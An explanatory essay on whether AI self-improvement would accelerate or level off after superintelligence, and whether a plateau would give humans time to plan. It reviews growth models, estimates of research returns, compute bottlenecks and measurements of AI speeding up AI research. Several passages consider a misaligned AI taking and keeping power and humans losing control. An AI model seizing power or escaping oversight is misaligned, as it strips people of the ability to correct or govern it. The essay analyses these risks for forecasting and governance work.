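# Would self-improving AI level off after superintelligence, and would that give humans time to plan?

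## What would level off, and what would count as a window for humans

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If each round makes the next one larger or quicker, AI progress accelerates for a time, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. The expected result is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No growth process speeds up forever, so the explosion would slow at some point, and AI capability might then plateau, staying high but rising little. Whether people could use a plateau to catch up with events and decide what comes next depends on how capable AI is by then, how long the plateau lasts and who is in charge when it starts.

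### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

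Good didn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each round of improvement would take. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how the process could fizzle. A first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, that generation improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, and the gains keep shrinking. Each machine would still design a better one, as Good's argument requires, but the explosion would end almost as soon as it began.

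*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, allows for a loop made up of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, rather than a single program that rewrites its own code, so long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Heavier use of AI in research does not by itself demonstrate such a loop. The paper reserves "autonomous" for loops in which AI systems do most of the work with limited human direction. The difference matters a lot to anyone hoping to steer the process, because people who still run part of the loop can slow it from inside.

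AI companies now treat recursive self-improvement as a research programme. Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) that laboratories and investors were organising around the possibility that the self-improvement loop is beginning to close, and that Lilian Weng had left the start-up she co-founded to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. A month later, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

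### Level, gain and growth rate

A forecast that AI progress will "level off" may refer to the level of capability, the absolute gain per year, or the growth rate, which is the percentage gain per year. If an index of capability rises from 100 to 200 in one year and to 300 in the next, the level has tripled and the gain has held at 100 points a year, but the growth rate has fallen from 100% to 50%. Although capability has not plateaued, an analyst who tracks the growth rate will report a sharp slowdown, while one who tracks the annual gain will report steady progress.

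In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out how limiting each quantity changes the curve. A limit on the level makes the curve flatten out. A limit on the yearly gain makes it a straight line that keeps climbing. A limit on the growth rate makes it exponential, which means the level multiplies by the same factor every year. The table shows the three cases with invented numbers. In the capped-level column, the index closes half of the remaining distance to 400 each year.

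| Year | Level capped at 400 | Yearly gain capped at 100 | Growth rate capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 325 | 300 | 400 |
| 3 | 363 | 400 | 800 |
| 4 | 381 | 500 | 1,600 |
| 10 | about 400 | 1,100 | 102,400 |

Of the three indexes, only the capped level plateaus. But it rises fastest in the first year, so it would be hard to tell from early data which limit applies.

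Ord thinks a minimum generation time is a particularly likely cause of a capped growth rate. Generation time is how long one turn of the self-improvement loop takes. Designing a new technology for printing chips takes decades, developing better methods for a model's main training run takes months, and changing the software wrapped around a finished model can take seconds. AI might shorten all of these, but each probably has some minimum. Suppose the minimum is one month and every turn improves the AI by 10%. The growth rate then stops rising, but the index still more than triples every year. If each turn instead adds a fixed 10 points, the index rises by 120 points a year. AI progress could therefore stop accelerating and still be far too fast for any legislature to keep up with.

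He expects the level to saturate too, but later. In his sequence, human researchers first drive ordinary exponential growth. AI then takes over more of the work and the generation time shrinks, so the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues as a much faster exponential and finally plateaus. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which self-improvement could in principle produce growth that approaches infinity at a finite date, but frictions and limits typically reduce growth rates long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Both accounts are based on how finite systems generally behave, not on measurements of where growth would slow for AI. The limit could come from the algorithms, the chips, the training data or physics.

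The choice of scale can also create or hide a plateau. Elo ratings measure skill at chess and Go, and each fixed increase in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so the same progress looks exponential when plotted as odds of winning. Similarly, a system that goes from 99% to 99.9% of answers correct barely moves on a chart of success rates, but its average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000. The second measure is more useful for deciding whether to let the system run a power grid. A benchmark score may level off only because it is close to the maximum.

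### Three tests for a window

A window is a period in which people have enough time and control to deliberate and carry out what they decide. A plateau provides one only if it passes three tests.

To count as a window for humans, a plateau must last long enough for them to plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, terms of political office normally run for years, and finding a replacement for a leader can take months or longer. They doubt that superintelligent help would necessarily shorten these processes by much, since their speed depends on human brains and institutional calendars. A plateau of a few months might let a government find out what had happened to it, but a constitutional settlement would take far longer.

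A plateau would count as a window only if people could still make decisions and enforce them. A parliament whose laws were ignored by AI-run agencies would not meet this condition. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, in the Future of Life Institute's explainer *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (2025), describes the explosion as a possible point of no return, because humanity could not regain control of AI systems if it lost it then. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would keep whatever power it had taken even if it never improved again. A small group of humans could also take power and keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that power-seekers could entrench themselves using AI of only intermediate ability, and that nobody could then ask a later superintelligence to restore the balance, because the same people would control it.

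A plateau gives humans time to plan only if the decisions that matter are still open. Before anyone knows who will reach superintelligence first, the United States and China each have a reason to agree to share the benefits; MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that both would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason. Even a short intelligence explosion may be enough to decide the winner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use, so that improvements amplify themselves while the number is above 1. In the model, even a brief period above 1 can leave a lasting lead in capability. This result comes from a simulation with assumed parameters, but it shows how progress could level off and still leave a ranking of powers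 that nobody can change.

People would want a window for two purposes, recovery and planning. Recovery means regaining understanding and control after rapid change. People would need to learn which AI systems run what, what the new technologies make possible, and whose orders the machines follow. Planning means choosing long-run arrangements, such as how to divide resources beyond Earth or what rights digital beings should have. Recovery could succeed in a shorter window, and it probably has to come first. Planning depends more on the third test, because by the time a society recovers, others may already have claimed what it wanted to deliberate about.

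### Plateaus and deliberate pauses

AI could level off before reaching superintelligence. Ord lists this as a possible ending, in which limitations in the AI that started the process stall self-improvement early. Human experts could then still check much of what the AI produced, and governments would face a powerful but more familiar kind of technology. All three tests would be easier to pass, although people could still misuse the time.

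A plateau above superintelligence is the harder case because humans would depend on AI advisers they could not fully check. The second test would depend on whether those advisers were trustworthy and who had access to them. Good's condition that the machines be docile applies fully here. The people in charge would have better advice than any government has ever had if the machines met that condition, but otherwise the length of the plateau would hardly matter.

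A deliberate pause is a halt or slowdown that people choose. Ord mentions enforced pauses at set capability levels as one possible restriction on self-improvement, alongside limits on how much capability may rise per month. Further progress remains technically possible during a pause, so a developer who breaks the rules can pull ahead, which can't happen at a ceiling set by technical limits. But people can choose when to pause, including before the AI becomes dangerous, whereas they can't choose where a technical ceiling lies. Somebody must also already have the authority to impose a pause, and that authority is part of what the pause is meant to protect. Forecasting a pause therefore requires evidence about politics and verification, rather than the evidence about research returns and physical limits used to forecast a plateau.

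### Two views of the same curve

Those who expect a usable window point out that growth saturates, and add that the approach to superintelligence may be gradual. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Paul Christiano, then at the US government's AI Safety Institute, thought runaway self-improvement was possible but a slow ramp more likely, with AI becoming steadily more useful to AI research and humanity getting a chance to intervene. In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue that a slow climb would help because safety researchers would know what kind of system they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable, and because public concern could increase the amount of such work, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. These are guesses about the climb towards superintelligence, and they apply only partly to a plateau afterwards. Researchers would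 still gain from studying a system that had stopped changing, but they could no longer prevent it from becoming powerful.

Those who expect no window agree that progress will level off, but think this will happen too late to help. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, warn that extremely dangerous capabilities could emerge before the world is ready, and that safeguards adequate at one level of technology could quickly become insufficient. This could happen even if growth doesn't accelerate, since, as Ord observes, a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate that pace with the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours and given President Kennedy 20 minutes to choose his response. On this view, the important decisions are made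 before progress levels off, and whoever holds power when it does will keep it.

Since both camps expect an eventual plateau, choosing between them takes a series of narrower judgements. Each depends on the ones before it:

1. Does self-improvement speed up or fade? This turns on the returns to research: how many times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, progress accelerates.
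2. Do measurements of real AI research support that estimate?
3. How fast and how far could software improve on a fixed stock of chips, and would it stop below or above superintelligence?
4. When would new chips, factories and energy supplies restart growth? The answer sets the length of the plateau.
5. Could humans still decide and enforce during that interval?
6. Which long-run choices would remain open by then?
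7. If a natural window looks too short, too late or too uncertain to rely on, could people create one by pausing?

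## Estimating whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down

Better AI supplies more research effort, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort than the last. Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows down otherwise. Economists had already studied these two effects in ordinary technological progress, and several recent forecasts of an intelligence explosion start from one of their equations.

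### From Jones's equation to a growth law

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as part of a theory called semi-endogenous growth. If A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work and can't exceed 1. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which falls as A rises unless L rises too. A constant number of researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth in technology. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population that supplied the researchers.

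AI could supply the researchers instead. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord sets out the substitution that recent models use. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI can do research as well as people can. Doubling A then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so labour L equals C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

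dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays constant, δ × C^λ is also a constant, k. The growth law is then dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β.

When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Researchers call this a fizzle, although A keeps rising and never levels off. A grows linearly when p is 0 and with the square of time when p is one half. When p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and doublings shorten so quickly that A would reach infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

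Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, since the law would stop fitting before then. Acceleration also doesn't have to lead to a singularity. If dA/dt equalled A × log A instead of a power of A, A would eventually outgrow every exponential but remain finite on every date. A power law leaves out this intermediate case, so a forecaster who detects acceleration shouldn't treat the date when A becomes infinite in such a model as a prediction.

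A also measures efficiency here, not intelligence. The law describes a growing population of equally able AI researchers. Ord considers the law something of a lower bound on what could happen, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

### What the returns to research mean

The letter r has two meanings in this literature. Ord uses it for the power, 1 + λ − β. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, use it for the ratio λ/β, the number of doublings in software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and Forethought's is 2. From here on, r means the ratio.

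Eth and Davidson use a toy model to explain the threshold between progress speeding up and slowing down. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need three months for the first and four AIs need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, two AIs finish the second doubling in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. Progress speeds up as long as the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the number of AIs doubles.

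More generally, if r stays constant and λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, with twice the workforce to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table gives the total time for a run of doublings, as a multiple of the time the first one took.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
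|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 | 1,023 | about 1 million |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 | 53 | about 1,100 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 | 6.3 | about 8 |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Twenty doublings multiply efficiency by about a million. If the first doubling takes a month, all twenty take about eight months at an r of 1.2 but about 91 years at an r of 0.7. Small errors in r therefore cause very large errors in long-range forecasts.

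Over the first few doublings, however, the two cases look much alike. At an r of 0.7, efficiency still rises 32-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined. People might therefore not know for most of a year that self-improvement was slowing down.

### Estimating r from past research

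Human researchers still do much of the work of improving AI software, so Eth and Davidson estimated r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Their main evidence is the research group Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

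Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also roughly estimated an r of about 4 for algorithms in general. They based this on the median class of algorithm improving by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by about 7% a year. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

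Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates by judgement. Fine-tuning a finished model, or improving the software wrapped around it, brings gains on top of those from better training methods. Including these gains might double r, and including new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4. However, all the historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments, and each increase in scale opened up algorithms that nobody had tried at that size. Both benefits would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed, so Eth and Davidson cut their estimate to about 0.5 to 2.

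That last cut matters more than any of the measurements because it moves the bottom of the range from the threshold to well below it, yet it isn't derived from any data set. Whether self-improvement would speed up on a fixed stock of chips therefore depends heavily on how much AI research needs computing power, as opposed to ideas.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

A process runs no faster than its slowest part allows. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be made arbitrarily fast but the other tenth can't speed up at all. The whole algorithm can then become at most ten times faster. If AI supplied unlimited thinking but experiments still needed scarce chips, experiments could limit the speed of self-improvement in the same way.

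How serious this is depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, abundant thinking can replace experiments, and progress accelerates whenever r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r is higher, and would be 2 if, for instance, computing power and labour had equal weight in research. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps useful research effort however many AI researchers there are, so progress could accelerate only if new ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

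They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If laboratories respond by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and staff are good substitutes. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee, which gives an estimate for σ of 2.58.

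Whitfill and Wu tried a second specification, in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the best current model. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. With this specification, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

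The data aren't enough to tell which of the two specifications is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and their headcounts mix researchers with other staff. They had no data series for research computing, so they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They based that ratio on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption in effect fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

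The two specifications still help show where the disagreement lies. Forethought's main reply to the bottleneck objection is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. That holds if experiments stay the same size. If researchers have to test their ideas near the scale of the best model, the number of experiments doesn't change, because better software increases that model's effective size as fast as it reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size.

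Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Small experiments clearly help, but in Whitfill and Wu's equations, a fixed thousandfold reduction in the computing power that experiments need doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. To affect that, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, for example by learning from a thousandth of full scale this year and a millionth later. Nobody yet knows whether it could, and we would learn more about r from finding out than from another decade of efficiency figures.

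### Why efficiency and capability both matter

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

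His own model divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, so it rises when AI does them better or with less computing power.

With a fixed number of chips and people, progress keeps accelerating only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If efficiency rises alone, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If capability rises alone, the same total amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Tadepalli therefore calculates two values of r, one for efficiency and one for capability. The smaller value determines what happens in the long run, so both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

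The efficiency value is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that the software has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The resulting value is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

To estimate the capability value, he uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and since 2023 the length of task that the best models complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days. He attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to extra computing power. He also estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The remaining human tasks limit how much research can be done in total, so reducing them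 raises that limit steeply. This gives a capability value of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60% figure is based on little data. Only 15 of METR's tasks with measured human times took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. But the conclusion that capability is improving fast enough is fairly robust. Even at the bottom of Tadepalli's range for how task lengths are distributed, the capability value is about 1.4 if his other inputs don't change.

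Tadepalli varied all the inputs together in 200,000 simulated draws. Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. He warns that the 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Lowering the central estimate of progress on efficiency by about 6% would stop self-sustaining acceleration in the model.

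The efficiency value also depends on what counts as research effort. It is 1.07 when effort is measured by staff numbers at leading laboratories. Including the computing power used in experiments would lower it to about 0.8, based on growth figures that Tadepalli reports. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, so using their numbers instead would raise the value to about 4.4.

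Estimates of efficiency progress vary just as widely. One of the four that Tadepalli pools comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Most of the gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 came from innovations whose benefit depended on scale. The gains that didn't depend on scale were only about 9% a year, which would give an r of about 0.1. If a fixed stock of chips made the scale-dependent gains unavailable, self-improvement should slow down rapidly.

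The table lists the central estimates of r, with Tadepalli's efficiency value in the last row. A dash means that neither report gives a range for that estimate.

| What improved | Central estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (training) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Tadepalli |
| Data efficiency in learning by trial and error | 1.6 | – | Forethought |
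| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | – | Forethought |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Tadepalli |
| AI software, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which favours acceleration, but they all come from a period when computing power was growing. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so it can't be used to answer the bottleneck objection. It also leaves out full automation of AI research and AI that is better than any human at choosing what to investigate, both of which could make an explosion more likely. On this evidence, acceleration on a fixed stock of chips is about as likely as not, so plans should allow for both outcomes.

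### The case that progress would slow early

Thorstad rejects what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty newly approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in labour and capital sustained Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years.

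These examples show that returns diminish, but r already accounts for that. Thorstad accepts that many advocates already build diminishing returns into their models. Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Because productivity fell eighteen-fold, the industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort to keep up that pace, or roughly four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. Davidson's own estimates for computing hardware, which Forethought says may be somewhat high, were about 5 to 7. So r for chip research stayed far above the threshold even though productivity fell steeply.

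His doubt that r would stay high is better supported. Every estimate of r is an average over a limited period, and a long explosion would need returns to stay high through many rounds of improvement. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. They see no reason for that limit to lie just above human level. They suggest that humans are only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and that the first AI able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up. The brain's example suggests that AI could learn more efficiently, but it doesn't show how fast r would fall along the way.

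Both sides can use human population growth as a precedent. In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time. Ord cites a counterexample from the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over roughly the last million years the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size, which is faster than exponential. But Thorstad notes that a well-known 1960 paper extended the population curve and calculated that the population would become infinite by 2026, whereas by 2019 the United Nations expected it to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth can therefore stay faster than exponential for a very long time without any sign of when it will stop.

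Felten made a more specific argument, based on chess, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in a straight line for more than thirty years, even though both computing power and the algorithms had improved exponentially. If designing better machines is like chess, he argued, each doubling of a machine's intelligence adds only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. Intelligence at time T would then grow in proportion to T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. With intelligence as A in the growth law and λ set at 1, that is close to an r of 0.5. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design works this way but didn't claim to know it, and he said believers in an explosion had to show otherwise.

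According to Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), some readers replied that steady gains in Elo amount to exponential gains in quality. The odds of winning do grow exponentially with the Elo lead. On Felten's definition, a 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a 1,000-point lead means about 300 to 1. He later acknowledged in a Freedom to Tinker post (2018) that quantifying intelligence to support claims about its growth is complicated.

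But the growth law depends on how much more research a given amount of computing power can produce, which neither Elo points nor odds of winning measure. The nearest equivalent for chess compares the software's efficiency at a given strength with programmers' effort. Epoch AI's estimate from this comparison is the 0.8 in the table. Chess is evidence for a fizzle, but a much milder one than Felten's formula implies, and the estimate's range includes 1.

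Thorstad extends the point to Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, where researchers also found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that transistors per chip rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The growth law allows acceleration without a matching gain in intelligence, because it needs only cheaper research labour. But his objection does apply to forecasters who infer a millionfold gain in intelligence from a millionfold gain in efficiency. Self-improvement could accelerate through twenty doublings and produce AI that is much cheaper to run but only moderately better at the hardest problems. Progress might then level off below superintelligence even if r stayed above 1 for most of the way.

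### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the opposite conclusion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He said the central question was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking an AI can do after it uses its current thinking to improve its algorithms or get faster or more computers. He knew the argument Felten would later make. If performance rises only with the logarithm of effort, each round of reinvestment adds less than the last and the total gain quickly approaches a limit, so there is no intelligence explosion.

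He thought human evolution was evidence against the idea that each gain in intelligence takes exponentially more work. If it did, one might expect the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* to have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it didn't. Natural selection kept producing large gains with a fairly steady amount of work even though it is a blind process, so an intelligent designer might do better.

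Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument greatly oversimplified. It concerns how hard it is to improve brains by selection, which is little evidence about how much faster a cleverer researcher improves software. Thorstad's criticism of a similar argument also applies. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued for high returns by noting that Alan Turing, only somewhat more able than an average person, designed something vastly better, the computer. Thorstad objects that this example is a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Hominid evolution covers a longer period but is also a single example, and it ended at human intelligence, whereas the question about AI concerns improvement beyond that level.

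Yudkowsky also argues that we would underestimate what AI could do if we extrapolated from past growth. People invented farming, science and computers but couldn't use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so its growth curve should be steeper than any in human history.

The growth law already includes part of this feedback, since better software means more AI researchers. It leaves out improvements in the quality of their thinking, and Tadepalli's model counts those only as efficiency on tasks humans can do. If quality matters as much as Yudkowsky believes, the published estimates of r are too low. The best evidence that quality matters is the gap between outstanding and ordinary human researchers, but nobody has measured how much a further improvement of that kind would contribute to research.

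The two sides also disagree about how much ability helps in overcoming obstacles. Yudkowsky expects a capable agent to look for ways around whatever slows it down, and Eth and Davidson propose such workarounds for the computing bottleneck. Thorstad replies that easy ideas run out because of the subject itself, whoever does the research, so replacing people with AI won't remove the problem. Both can be right, since an AI might find ways around many particular bottlenecks while r still falls with every round. Progress would then speed up at first and slow down later.

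When returns are close to the threshold, extrapolating past trends is a poor guide. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to shut it down after 28 minutes. A small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay, which slowed the reaction. If all of them had emerged immediately, the same rate of multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance because he understood the physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how software improves. Most of their central estimates of r are so close to 1 that a modest error would reverse the forecast.

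## Checking the estimate against measured AI research progress

Most estimates of r are so close to the threshold that measurements from inside AI companies could change the forecast in either direction. A forecaster would want to know how much faster AI makes research staff work, how much faster AI systems improve as a result, and whether that pace of improvement is still rising. Staff speed is the easiest for companies to ask about, but the answers are easy to misread because staff can work several times faster while AI progress barely speeds up.

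### From faster staff to faster progress

AI assistance directly speeds up research, but not the supply of chips or data. Research also has diminishing returns. For these reasons, the blogger Linch argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of research work.

Tadepalli estimates that 46% of the growth in task length comes from software. On that estimate, if the contribution from computing power keeps its old pace, software must improve about 3.2 times as fast for overall progress to double. If the pace of software progress rises with the square root of research labour, staff would have to work about ten times as fast to achieve this. On the same assumptions, staff who worked twice as fast would speed up overall progress by only 19%.

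The result depends heavily on the square root. If software progress rose with labour to the power of 0.7, speeding up staff fivefold would be enough to double overall progress, but at a power of 0.3 it would take a speed-up of nearly fiftyfold. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, puts the research speed-up at Anthropic at about ten times, according to Linch. Her figure fits the example but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has measured the exponent well enough.

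Other estimates of how much AI speeds up staff are much lower. Earlier in 2026, the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

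People also report larger gains in speed than in the value of what they produce. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. They thought AI tools had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. If they are right, the benefit will keep growing through March 2027, but by a smaller percentage than in the previous year.

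Even a reliable figure for overall progress wouldn't show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose AI now improves at twice its old pace. If it stays at that pace, it makes two years' worth of progress every year. If the pace instead doubles again after each two years' worth of progress, the next three two-year steps take twelve, six and three months, and the infinite series of steps takes two years in total. Linch thinks a fourfold and then an eightfold speed-up may follow the present one, but a single measured doubling is equally consistent with a pace that never rises again.

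### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

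Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) quotes the assessment at length. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures for algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, staff surveys and counts of code written. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

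METR's main public evidence is that the scores of Anthropic's models began rising faster on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. From October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

The estimate depends heavily on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training runs finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They make it less likely, but they all come from one company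 within a few months, and another year of scores would be much better evidence of a lasting change.

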